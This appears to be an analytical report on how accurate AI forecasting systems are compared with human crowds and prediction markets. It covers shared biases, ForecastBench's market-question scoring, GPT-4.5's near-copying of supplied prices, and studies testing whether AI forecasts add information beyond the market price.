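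The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were also too high before November 2022, by about 7 points if we weight Spiro's topics by their number of questions, and were close to unbiased afterwards. Chance alone would rarely produce a bias that large over so many questions, unless many of them depended on the same events. Superforecasters showed almost no such bias in the tournament that Satopää and colleagues studied, so a model is more likely to share this error with ordinary forecasters than with the best ones.

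But the lean accounts for only a small part of the total error. If the models are 12 points too high on average and the crowd 7, their biases add about 0.12 × 0.07 = 0.008 to the mean product of their errors, while the crowd's Brier score was 0.084. A constant lean is also much easier to correct, by lowering every forecast a little, than errors that differ from question to question.

Schoenegger and colleagues noticed that the models, like people, also tend to give round numbers. The models gave exactly 50% in 38 forecasts and never gave 49% or 51%. This hardly affects accuracy, because rounding to the nearest ten percentage points moves a forecast by at most five points, which adds no more than 0.0025 to the expected Brier score if the original forecast was right.

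Some models may share the human consensus's errors because their developers trained them to match it. Levy, for example, trained small models to match Polymarket prices.

A system can also take in the consensus when it makes a forecast. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and asked them to reconsider their forecasts. Both models became more accurate, and forecasts further from the median moved more. Cassi AI's forecasting system does something similar on market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. If its forecast differs a lot from the market price, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. It makes sense if the goal is the best forecast, but it also makes the system more likely to be wrong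 when the market is wrong.

One of the best-known market biases is favourite–longshot bias. People who bet on horses often overpay for outsiders, which win less often than their odds imply. If prediction markets have the same bias, events priced at 5% should happen less than 5% of the time. A model that avoids extreme probabilities would also overestimate unlikely events, so it could share this error with a market without having learned it from one.

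There seems to be no direct test of whether models and markets share this bias, and the Kalshi results offer little evidence that they do. In 81 of the 254 forecasts where the price was below 10% or above 90%, Claude gave the unlikely outcome a much higher probability than the price did. But the unlikely outcome seems to have happened in almost 20% of those 81 cases, so if anything its price was too low. We would need the results of all 254 forecasts to know whether Kalshi traders overpay for unlikely outcomes in general.

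Clear examples of models and people missing the same event are hard to find. The best is the 5% chance that both gave to AI solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, which fits Scott Alexander's observation that both underestimate AI progress. On Spiro's earlier technology questions, however, both overestimated progress, so any bias they share about technology does not always run in the same direction.

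### Is the consensus still human?

Models and crowds could also come to share errors because people consult AI before they forecast. Spiro's second study looked for this on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched. It compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first one after the start of February 2023, and fitted

change in the crowd's forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (model's forecast − old forecast)

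The second term adjusts for the tendency of both people and models to move towards the truth as evidence comes in. With that adjustment, the estimate for β₂ was 0.023, meaning the crowd moved about 2% of the way towards the models. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the models may have had no influence on the crowd.

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Spiro calculates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. An influence of 7% would not be trivial, because the crowd moved only about 6% of the way towards the outcome over the same period (estimated β₁ = 0.061).

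The timing makes any influence even harder to find. The crowd's second forecast came about two months after ChatGPT launched, when few people can have been using it to forecast. The forecasts that represent AI's influence came from later models, which may have had access to some of the outcomes. Metaculus also reports a median, which barely moves if a small minority copies an AI. The result therefore gives no reason to think that AI had changed Metaculus forecasts by early 2023, and we can't use it to draw conclusions about 2026.

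*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) studied how much people use machine forecasts when they see them. In an eight-month tournament held before ChatGPT, with questions on subjects such as exchange rates, only some participants saw forecasts from statistical models. By comparing the two groups, the researchers estimated that people gave 86% of the weight to their own view and 14% to the machine's. The variance of people's forecasts fell from 0.073 to 0.052.

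If everyone in the crowd gives the same machine forecast even 14% weight, the gap between the crowd and the machine shrinks by 14% and the squared gap by 26%. The machine then appears closer to the human consensus although its forecasts haven't changed. If the machine is 20 points too high, it also pushes the crowd's forecast up by almost 3 points, and adding more people doesn't remove this error.

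Abeliuk and colleagues also found that people preferred machine forecasts that fitted what they already believed. That would tend to preserve errors that people and machines share, because people would pay less attention to a machine that disagreed with the crowd for good reasons than to one that repeated the crowd's mistake.

People may rely more on an assistant they can talk to. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave language-model assistants to people answering forecasting questions, in an experiment with 991 participants. One assistant followed good forecasting practice, while another was overconfident and neglected base rates, the frequencies with which similar events happen. Help from an assistant made people more accurate, with no consistent sign that it made their forecasts less diverse. This is somewhat reassuring, but the spread of a crowd's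 forecasts can't rule out a shared error on its own, because it can stay the same while their average moves towards the AI's forecast.

The effect probably varies a good deal between people. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a pilot study using Polymarket, found that the benefit of people working with AI depended on a particular kind of human skill. If so, results from practised Metaculus forecasters may not carry over to a market full of casual bettors.

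Market prices may also reflect AI forecasts, because Polymarket and Kalshi both allow automated trading. A price doesn't show how many of the orders behind it came from AI systems or from people who had just consulted one, and there seem to be no good public estimates of that share. Traders have had more reason to use AI forecasters as the systems have become as accurate as the best people, so a price from late 2026 is probably less independent of AI than the Metaculus forecasts of early 2023.

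## How much of a benchmark score can be earned by repeating the market price?

A forecaster can earn most of a good score on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the market price. In August 2026 the superforecasters had a Brier Index of 75.6 on these questions, while a forecaster who answers 50% every time gets 50. A program that submitted every supplied price unchanged would have scored 70.93, about 82% of the way from 50 to the superforecasters' score.

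### GPT-4.5's shortcut

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 came close to repeating the market prices in its prompt. It had the best score of any model on market questions, even though OpenAI had released it in February and several newer models had since joined the benchmark. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the supplied prices. It gave exactly the supplied price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price.

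Copying improves the score because the price is already an accurate forecast, and it reflects news that GPT-4.5 had no access to.

Bastani and colleagues wrote that copying the market price "reveals little about underlying capabilities". A few lines of code could do it, but only on questions that already have a market. Copying also makes progress harder to see. A model that always copies is exactly as accurate as the price, so a much better model that also copies will get about the same score. Among models that saw the price, the best scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year, compared with 0.036 among models that didn't.

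### From a forecast to a Brier Index

Dominus traced how the Tournament leaderboard scores market questions through the benchmark's published code:

1. For each resolved question, take the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.
2. Subtract the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due.
3. Average the results over all the forecaster's resolved market questions. This is the adjusted score.
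4. Add the anchor, which is the market price's average squared error over the whole pool of resolved market questions. On August 11, 2026 it was 0.076935.
5. Take the square root, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 100.

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance to an event that the market priced at 20%, and the event doesn't happen. Steps 1 and 2 give 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, so the model did worse than the market on this question. The anchor then turns the average difference from the market back into something like an ordinary Brier score. The anchor is the same for every forecaster, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

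A forecaster who submitted the price from the due date would have an adjusted score of exactly zero. The price in the prompt is ten days older and its Brier score is about 0.0076 worse, so a forecaster who copies it should have an adjusted score of about 0.0076.

| | Adjusted score | Plus the anchor | Square root | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 0.2344 | 76.6 |
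| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 0.2442 | 75.58 |
| Due-date price, copied | 0 | 0.0769 | 0.2774 | 72.26 |
| Supplied price, copied | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 0.2907 | 70.93 |

The figures for copying assume the copier answers a typical mix of questions. Dominus considers a score of 72.26 one that a copier could not get, because nobody was shown the due-date price. That is true of a model that has only its prompt, but a system with web search may be able to look up the price on the day it submits, which would add 1.33 points to its score without any forecasting.

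The anchor changes as more questions resolve, so scores from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. The anchor had risen by 37% because market prices had larger errors on the questions that resolved in between.

The change in the anchor also makes the improvement in the best AI score look too small. In April, Good Judgment reported a Brier Index of 75.8 for the best AI. With that month's anchor of about 0.056, that is an adjusted score of about +0.002, slightly worse than the due-date price. In August, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220. Comparing the published 75.8 with 76.6 shows a gain of less than one point.

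### How many forecasters beat the price?

Dominus also tested whether each forecaster on ForecastBench beat the market. The data contain 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, from 33 rounds. Dominus kept the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved questions, leaving out a few dummy forecasters. It then resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to get a 95% interval for its adjusted score.

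Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to allow for lucky results among so many entries. This procedure limits the expected share of reported findings that are false to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the test compares them with the due-date price, which is ten days newer. A forecaster who copied the supplied price would also score worse than the due-date price, and with enough questions could be among the 442. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored at or below 70.93, the score for copying the supplied price. The other 69 scored higher, though luck may explain many of those results.

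The test also had little chance of finding a winner. To be the only entry to survive the correction, a forecaster would need a p-value below about 0.0001, but the smallest that 2,000 resamples can produce is 0.0005. The test would have missed even five outstanding forecasters. More resamples would probably not have changed the result, because the strongest entry, Cassi's system from May 2026, had a p-value of 0.004.

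The superforecasters came next, with a p-value of 0.017. The 95% interval for their adjusted score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, and Cassi's runs from −0.0403 to −0.0055. If Dominus had tested only these two, both would count as significantly better than the market. Dominus argues that it is fair to judge them as if no others had been tested, because others had already singled them out. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi in July, and Good Judgment's reply was about the superforecasters.

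This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark's designers chose as the standard of comparison before anyone knew how they would do, but less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi's system because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and Dominus tested it a few weeks later on largely the same questions. The correction is meant to deal with this kind of selection. An uncorrected test left 90 entries level with the market or above it. Dominus estimates that even if none of them had a real advantage, about two would come out significantly ahead by chance. Cassi's results on questions that resolve later would be better evidence.

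The superforecasters also started from the supplied price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Another described moving towards a more confident crowd. Comparing them with the AI systems is fair in this respect, but on market questions the comparison measures how much each side improved on a price, which is a different skill from forecasting without one.

The difficulty adjustment has its own weakness, because matching the market's score is easier on some questions than on others. A model with little information may answer 50% to everything. If the market price is also 50%, the model scores the same as the market, but if the price is 2%, it will usually score much worse. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when its price was closest to 50%, and worst when it was near 0 or 100%. The average difference between these two cases was 0.035,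 twice the superforecasters' lead over the market.

A forecaster who happened to get many toss-ups could therefore look better than they are. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100%, so the average score depends heavily on questions that traders considered almost settled. When Dominus corrected for the mix of questions the superforecasters had answered, using the pattern among the stronger entries, their adjusted score barely changed, going from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

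### The same models with and without the price

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without it. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 such runs. The median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Scores improved in 29 of the 30 runs. The median gain was 15.66 points, which adds about eight points to the overall score.

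Even when given the market price, the typical run scored almost three points less than it would have by copying that price. Converted back to Brier scores, the models' results improved from about 0.235 without the price to 0.102 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have given them 0.085. On average, the models' changes to the price made their scores worse.

Earlier models had the same problem. ForecastBench (2025) reported in the benchmark's first results that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when given the market price, scored 0.107 on market questions, worse than the public median's 0.089 and the superforecasters' 0.074. With news articles as well, it scored slightly worse, at 0.112. Copying the price should have helped scores even more then, because the benchmark still used the crowd forecast as a proxy for the outcome on open questions. At least for the score, GPT-4.5's shortcut was better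 than what Claude did.

ForecastBench's own models had no news in these runs, so the price gave them information about events since their training as well as the traders' judgment of those events. The 16-point gain therefore can't be attributed to the traders' judgment alone. A system that searches for news already has much of this information and would probably gain less from the price. Dominus had no paired runs for the systems that companies submit, so nobody outside those companies can say how much the supplied price adds to the systems' scores.

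The Institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard. That would leave readers no separate ranking of models' performance on market questions when the prompt omits the market price.

### Resemblance and mechanism

Several anonymous entries near the top of the Tournament leaderboard also stay close to the market. Dominus calculated the share of each entry's forecasts that were within half a percentage point of a market price. The share was 67% for red-lizard, 58% for blue-turtle and between 41% and 47% for several others.

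These figures don't prove that the systems copied the market price. Many of the benchmark's questions are about far-fetched events, and if the market puts the chance of one at 1%, a forecaster who has never seen the price may well say 1% too. Even a very high correlation leaves room for disagreement. If prices have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a correlation of 0.994 is compatible with typical gaps of about 3 points between forecast and price, which is a lot on a question priced at 2%.

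The evidence about GPT-4.5 is stronger because we know what information it had. Its prompt included the market price, it couldn't search for anything else, and a fifth of its answers matched the price exactly. The companies behind the anonymous entries haven't published what their systems receive. A system whose forecasts are close to market prices may have used the price in its prompt, looked it up, or read an article that quoted the odds. It may also have reached similar numbers from the same public information as the traders.

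A model may still use the market price when the prompt leaves it out. Bastani and colleagues point out that more capable models could search for relevant markets without being told to, which would make the two leaderboards less distinct. Getting an independent forecast from such a model would require controlling what it can find as well as what it is given.

A system can also beat the supplied price by copying a better one from another market. For example, a Manifold market with only a few traders might price an event at 30% while a busy Polymarket market prices it at 15%. If Polymarket's price is usually more accurate, a system that finds and submits it will beat the Manifold price on average without any judgment about the event. Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently or were "aggregating market prices with extra steps". Cassi's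 adjusted score doesn't settle this question, especially since its system is designed to compare its forecasts with the market price.

### Interest-rate decisions

The *Financial Times* tested an AI system in a setting where its use of market prices was easier to see. According to Good Judgment's July 2026 account, the newspaper compared the system with the market and with superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, and took steps to stop the system from using knowledge of later events. The AI did about as well as the market but no better.

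The system's written reasons suggest why. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it cited Polymarket and FedWatch, a tool from the exchange operator CME that converts interest-rate futures prices into probabilities. The newspaper concluded that the AI didn't yet have "the judgment to see where the market errs". A model's account of how it reached an answer isn't always accurate, but these reasons fit the scores.

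However, the AI departed from the market before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting. The market put the chance of a rate cut in the low 90s, and the superforecasters held at 100%. The AI dropped below 90% before it converged with them. The Federal Reserve cut rates, so departing from the market made the AI's forecast worse.

That meeting is weak evidence for the superforecasters' judgment, because an event with a 92% chance usually happens, and a 92% forecast then receives a Brier penalty of only 0.0064. The Federal Reserve makes eight scheduled rate decisions a year, so the whole test can have covered only about fourteen, which is too few to show whether the AI was slightly better or worse than the market.

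Longer records suggest that forecasters can beat this market. In an article cited in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, Joel Suss, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, found that superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024 and 2025. In another piece, quoted in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, Suss writes that they had also beaten the market in 2023. If so, the AI missed a chance to improve on the futures prices.

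Good Judgment goes further, arguing that an AI anchored to market trackers can't avoid following traders when they overreact to news. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, after which futures prices moved sharply towards no further rate rises. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI that only copied the price would have followed the market, but one that gave the price a lot of weight could still depart from it if it had reason to think traders had overreacted. The newspaper's test began after that episode, so it doesn't show how the newspaper's AI would have responded.

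### When copying is the right forecast

A forecaster who ignores an accurate market price is making a mistake. Suppose the price is typically 10 percentage points away from the best available probability, and the forecaster's own estimate is typically 20 points away. Submitting the estimate adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score, while submitting the price adds 0.01.

A better approach is to start from the price and adjust it for anything the traders don't know. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment:

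new odds = odds implied by the price × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. A price of 30% implies odds of 3 to 7. A forecaster might then find a court filing that is twice as probable if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. That changes the odds to 6 to 7, or a 46% chance. If they find nothing new, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the right forecast is still 30%.

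A forecast that matches the market price exactly can come from a program that only copies the price, or from a careful forecaster who looked for a reason to disagree with the market and found none. Both get the same score on that question. The careful forecaster should do better on questions where there is a good reason to disagree.

The adjustment is right only if the price doesn't already reflect the evidence. If traders have read the court filing, the 30% price already reflects it, and a forecaster who goes up to 46% has counted it twice. Language models can easily make this mistake, because most of what they know about a question is public and traders probably know it too. This mistake may partly explain why ForecastBench's own models did worse than the prices in their prompts.

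Bastani and colleagues objected that we can learn little about a model from its score if it copies the market price. They didn't object to copying as a way to forecast, though they said a model would do better with the current price than with one ten days old. Someone who wants the most accurate forecast has no reason to mind if a system uses the market, but someone deciding whether to pay for the system needs to know how much it improves on a price they can look up for free.

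Dominus suggests adding a line to the leaderboard showing the score earned by copying the market price, so that readers can compare entries with it. In August 2026, an entry with a Brier Index of 70 on market questions would have been 20 points above a forecaster who always answers 50%, but about one point below that line.

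## Do AI forecasts contain information that the market price lacks?

Language models that can't search for news add very little information to what the market price already contains. Systems that do search probably add more, but most of the evidence comes from tests on past events, where a search can return articles written after the forecast date.

A forecast can add information to the price even if it is much less accurate than the price. Suppose a market gives each of 100 events a 70% chance. Half of them have an 80% chance and half have a 60% chance, but the traders can't tell which are which. A model gives 50% to the likelier events and 30% to the others. Its expected Brier score is 0.29, worse than the market's 0.21, because every forecast is 30 points too low. But someone who noticed this could add 30 points to each forecast, get every probability right and score 0.20. A program that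 copies the price would score 0.21, better than the model, but it would add no information to the price.

### Subtracting the market's score

One tempting way to measure what a forecaster adds is to compare its score with the market's:

average lead over the market = market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

If all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting their Brier scores from the market's doesn't change their ranking, because the market's score is the same for each of them. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 model configurations. The best two models were GPT-4o, with 0.100, and GPT-4 Turbo, with 0.113. Their leads over the market were −0.031 and −0.044, so GPT-4o was still ahead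 by 0.013. Fourteen of the top fifteen configurations had the market price in their prompts, so a leaderboard of leads over the market would mostly have rewarded copying it.

The subtraction does change rankings when forecasters answer different questions, as in ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment, but the result is still a measure of accuracy.

### A regression with both forecasts

A better method comes from economics. In 1989 Ray Fair and Robert Shiller compared economic forecasts by putting them into the same regression, to see whether each helped to predict the outcome once the other was included. If a forecast adds nothing to another, economists say that the other encompasses it. For yes-or-no questions, the regression is

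log-odds of the event = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the price + β₂ × log-odds of the forecast

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50% and about 1.39 for 80%. If β₂ is zero, the AI forecast adds no information beyond the market price.

The estimate of β₂ becomes unstable when the forecast and the price are nearly equal. If a model copies the price exactly, coefficients of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4 all give the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish between them. If the model departs from the price on only a few questions, the coefficient depends on the outcomes of those few. The variance of β₂ grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two sets of log-odds. A correlation of 0.994, as between GPT-4.5's probabilities and the prices in its prompt, would make the standard error about nine times as large as with no correlation.

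Vaticinus Research tested how reliable the coefficient is by splitting each round's questions into random halves and ranking the models on each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. The correlation was probably low because there were too few questions. Near-copying of market prices can't be the main reason, since the overlap between forecasts and prices reported in the preprint would widen the margins of error only slightly.

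### Measuring the improvement in fit

The incremental log-likelihood measures what the forecast adds beyond the price, without dividing the credit between them. A tester fits the regression once with the price alone and once with both, then calculates how much adding the forecast improves the average log score. In the example of the 100 events, the improvement is about 0.024 nats per question.

The regression with the price alone can already shift or rescale the prices, so a forecaster gets little credit for correcting prices that are uniformly too high.

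Adding any variable to a regression, even random numbers, improves its fit to the data used to estimate it. Random numbers would improve the total fit here by about half a nat on average, so the tester subtracts 1/(2N) nats per question, where N is the number of questions. Suppose a model's forecasts improve the total by 1.5 nats over 250 questions, or 0.006 per question. Subtracting 1/500 leaves 0.004. Even this could be luck, because random numbers would improve the total by 1.5 nats or more about 8% of the time. With 50 questions, the correction would be 0.01 nats per question, larger than most of the contributions researchers have measured for language models.

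Among events that a market prices at 70%, a forecaster who can separate those with a 72% chance from those with a 68% chance adds about 0.001 nats. To add 0.09 nats, the forecaster would have to separate events with an 89% chance from events with a 51% chance.

### ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026

Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, applied this measure to about 371,000 forecasts that language models made on ForecastBench between July 2024 and May 2026. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Their average contribution was 0.0046 nats before the correction and 0.0012 after it, and it didn't rise over time. Models released by mid-2024 averaged 0.0014, while those released in 2026 averaged −0.0024. A negative figure means the forecasts improved the fit by less than random numbers typically would.

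Evidence on the newest models is limited because the 2026 rounds had only 40 to 100 resolved market questions each, compared with about 250 each in 2024 and 2025. The preprint came out in mid-June 2026, so it could count questions from that spring only if they had resolved within weeks or a few months. Prices are usually hardest to improve on shortly before a question resolves, so beating them may have been harder for the newer models.

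Most of the models also lacked access to the recent news that traders had. The result therefore shows that two years of better models did not make up for missing news, but it doesn't show what the same models would add if they could search. Systems from outside teams, some of which do search, averaged higher, at 0.0040 nats. That average falls to about zero without their best round, and Vaticinus Research treats the higher figure only as a reason to investigate further.

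The preprint covers only what it calls liquid markets, where there is enough activity for people to trade easily. That label overstates how market-like the data are, since they include Manifold, where people trade with play money, and Metaculus, which isn't a market.

Vaticinus Research also measured the superforecasters, because a near-zero result would mean little if nobody could score higher on these questions. The 23 who had answered enough market questions contributed 0.091 nats on average after the correction. On the same 56 questions, the language models contributed −0.003. The gap of 0.087 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so it is probably real but could be small. The preprint puts the superforecasters' contribution at about 75 times the models', but that ratio is unreliable because the smaller number is so close to zero.

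The superforecasters may also have had information newer than the price they were compared with. In the preprint, their median forecast scored 0.087 on these questions and the price scored 0.131, a lead of 0.044. Dominus found a lead of only 0.017 over the due-date price in the same round, which suggests that Vaticinus Research used the older price supplied with the questions. If so, about ten days of extra news may account for more than half of the superforecasters' lead. The models without search could not have benefited from that news.

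### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that an AI system can add information to the market price. The system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, starts with ten agents that each search for news and make a forecast. A supervising model looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to resolve them. It replaces the average forecast only if it is highly confident in the change. Because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, the system then multiplies the log-odds by √3, which turns 80% into 92%.

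Alur and colleagues first tested the system on past questions (a backtest). They ran it on 76 market questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round, both with and without the market price, and blocked the main prediction-market websites so it couldn't look up the price.

| | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

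The price alone scored 0.096. A model without search would have scored better by copying the price, but the system with search beat the price by 0.021 without seeing it. That lead could still be due to chance, since the superforecasters' slightly larger lead over the market on the same 76 questions had a p-value of 0.069. The system probably also had about ten days of news that the supplied price didn't reflect, which by Dominus's figures could account for more than a third of its lead.

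A second backtest covered 322 busier markets on politics, economics and AI, with forecasts at five dates for each. The price was more accurate than the system, with a score of 0.111 against 0.126. But the best weighted average of the two gave a third of the weight to the system and scored 0.106. The 95% interval for that weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, so the system's forecasts seem to have contained information that the price lacked.

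On the ForecastBench questions, the best weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price gave the system 87% of the weight, and combining the two brought no improvement. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing. However, the system's score in that comparison is 0.075, the same as the score of the version that had already received the price. If that version was used, adding the price again could hardly have helped much.

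Leaked information is a serious concern in both backtests. When the researchers asked about a chess player's rating as of July 2024, a search service returned a page that mentioned his results from December. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained such leaks. They used a language model to find leaks, and removing the forecasts it flagged hardly changed the score. But the model missed 9 of the 25 leaks that people found in a sample. The researchers also report this check for ForecastBench, not for the busier markets.

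Alur and colleagues rejected one of their own results because of leaks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076 on the busier markets, better than the market price, but they found that 17% of its searches had leaked later information, affecting 57% of the benchmark. Combining the researchers' own system with the price improved the score by only about 0.005, so a few undetected leaks could account for much of that gain.

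They also ran a live test in August 2025, where leaks were impossible because nobody knew the outcomes. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 without seeing the price, and the price scored 0.111. This sample is too small to show which was more accurate. The result is still encouraging, because the average of two different, equally accurate sets of forecasts is more accurate than either set. A larger live test could check this directly. For 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open, the researchers could measure only how far the forecasts were from the price, which doesn't show whether they contained information the price lacked.

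### Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that also tests models on events whose outcomes are not yet known. Every model receives the same news articles and current Kalshi prices. On 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sports, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market price had a score of 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006.

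GPT-5 saw the market price, so beating it would mean that GPT-5 had improved on it, but it might have done so without knowing anything more about the events. The prices had an average calibration error of 0.069, against 0.042 for GPT-5, so a simple statistical correction might have improved the prices as much. The incremental log-likelihood would help to distinguish extra information from better calibration, because its price-only regression already includes such a correction.

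Some leading models beat the market price when an event was still far off, but the price was more accurate in the final hours. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern on Kalshi, where Claude did best when it disagreed with prices near 50%.

Yang and colleagues also calculated the return from betting a dollar on every market according to each model's forecasts. Bets based on GPT-5's forecasts returned 94 cents per dollar, while bets based on the market's own probabilities returned 90 cents. None of the five models in their main results broke even.

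The betting rule lowers these returns because it requires a bet even when the model's forecast implies a loss on both sides. Suppose a Yes contract costs 62 cents, a No contract costs 41 cents, and the model gives the event a 60% chance. By that estimate, a dollar spent on Yes returns 97 cents on average and a dollar spent on No returns 98 cents. A sensible trader would buy neither, but the rule requires buying No. A model could therefore have useful information about some markets and still lose money overall.

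### Trading with real money

A forecaster can't expect to profit by agreeing with the market price, so trading profits are a natural test of whether it has information that the price lacks. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January to March 2026. The models could search the web and decide when to trade. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their capital.

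The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they started trading in February. They could search the whole exchange on Polymarket, but had a fixed list of 29 series of markets on Kalshi. The trading periods also differed in length, so the results don't show which platform's prices are easier to beat.

A version of Grok 4.20 made money on 71% of the Polymarket positions it held until the market resolved. To show that the model had information beyond the price, its contracts would have to win more often than the prices it paid imply. A trader who buys contracts at 90 cents should win about 90% of the time without any such information.

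A model can have information that the market price lacks and still lose money trading, because exploiting a small improvement on the price can cost more than it earns. If traders can buy a contract at 52 cents and sell it at 48, the midpoint is 50 cents. A model that correctly gives the event a 51.5% chance has improved on the midpoint, but loses half a cent on average for each contract it buys. A model that trades several times a day pays such costs each time. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) deals with this by holding the forecasts fixed and testing the trading decisions separately.

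Large fleets of AI agents trading cryptocurrencies in 2026 showed no ability to predict prices either, according to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026). But forecasting cryptocurrency prices is a different problem from forecasting elections or interest-rate decisions.

### Busy and quiet markets

Whether AI forecasts add information seems to depend a good deal on the number of people trading. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four openly available models from OpenAI and Meta on 4,974 past questions. The models received neither news nor the existing forecast, which was usually a market price or crowd forecast. The best model had a Brier score of 0.0946, against 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after a statistical correction. Combining all four models with the existing forecasts gave 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% over the corrected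 forecasts alone (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The weights for each forecast were based only on questions that had already resolved when it was made.

The models improved the score by 0.0037 on Manifold and 0.0048 on INFER, a crowd forecasting platform. On Polymarket the gain was only 0.0004, and the interval included zero. When Tiwari and colleagues sorted market and crowd questions by the number of participants or the amount of trading, the gain fell from 0.0020 in the least active quarter of questions to 0.0001 in the most active. This is likely because traders in busy markets have already used most of the information available to a language model.

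These were also tests on past events. Each model was tested only on questions asked at least a month after its stated training cutoff, but some training data may have been newer than the cutoff. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar (0.0023) but no longer statistically significant.

*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets where people bet on which words a company's executives will use in a call with investors. A cautious mixture of the market price and a model's revision of it consistently forecast better than the price alone. Predicting what someone will say is close to what language models learn to do in training, so they may add more information to the price in these markets than in markets on elections.

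### Which results conflict?

To compare these studies, we need to convert nats into Brier scores. If a combined forecast is well calibrated, its gain over the market price, measured in nats, is at least twice its gain in Brier score. A gain of 0.0012 nats is therefore equivalent to a Brier score gain of at most 0.0006.

| Forecaster | News | Test | Brier gain over the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single models (Vaticinus Research) | Mostly none | Live | 0.0006 at most |
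| Average of four models (Tiwari and colleagues) | None | Past events | 0.0010 |
| Four models weighted separately (Tiwari and colleagues) | None | Past events | 0.0025 |
| GPT-5 (Yang and colleagues) | Supplied articles | Live | 0.003 |
| AIA Forecaster, busier markets (Alur and colleagues) | Search | Past events | 0.005 |
| AIA Forecaster, ForecastBench (Alur and colleagues) | Search | Past events | 0.021 |
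| Superforecasters' median (Vaticinus Research) | Own research | Live | 0.044 |

The two studies of models without search seem to conflict, since one found almost no contribution and the other found a clear one. Most of the difference probably comes from how they combined the forecasts. Tiwari and colleagues used four models at once and weighted them differently on each platform, while Vaticinus Research added one model at a time. A plain average of the four models produced a gain of only 0.0010.

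Tiwari and colleagues found that showing models the market price cut their contribution by about half, as their forecasts moved closer to the price. Vaticinus Research found no drop, but its models contributed almost nothing even without the price, and it tested this on a single round. The study by Tiwari and colleagues is larger and provides better evidence. It suggests that someone who wants new information from a model should ask for its forecast before showing it the price.

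The AIA Forecaster's gains are consistent with the near-zero result for models without search, because it is a different kind of system, and with the losses in Prediction Arena, where the models had simple tools and had to trade as well as forecast. A gain of 0.005 implies that the combined forecast typically differed from the price by about seven percentage points. If the gain is real, a careful trader could probably profit from differences that large, even after costs. A live trading record for such a system would therefore be a strong test of the backtest.

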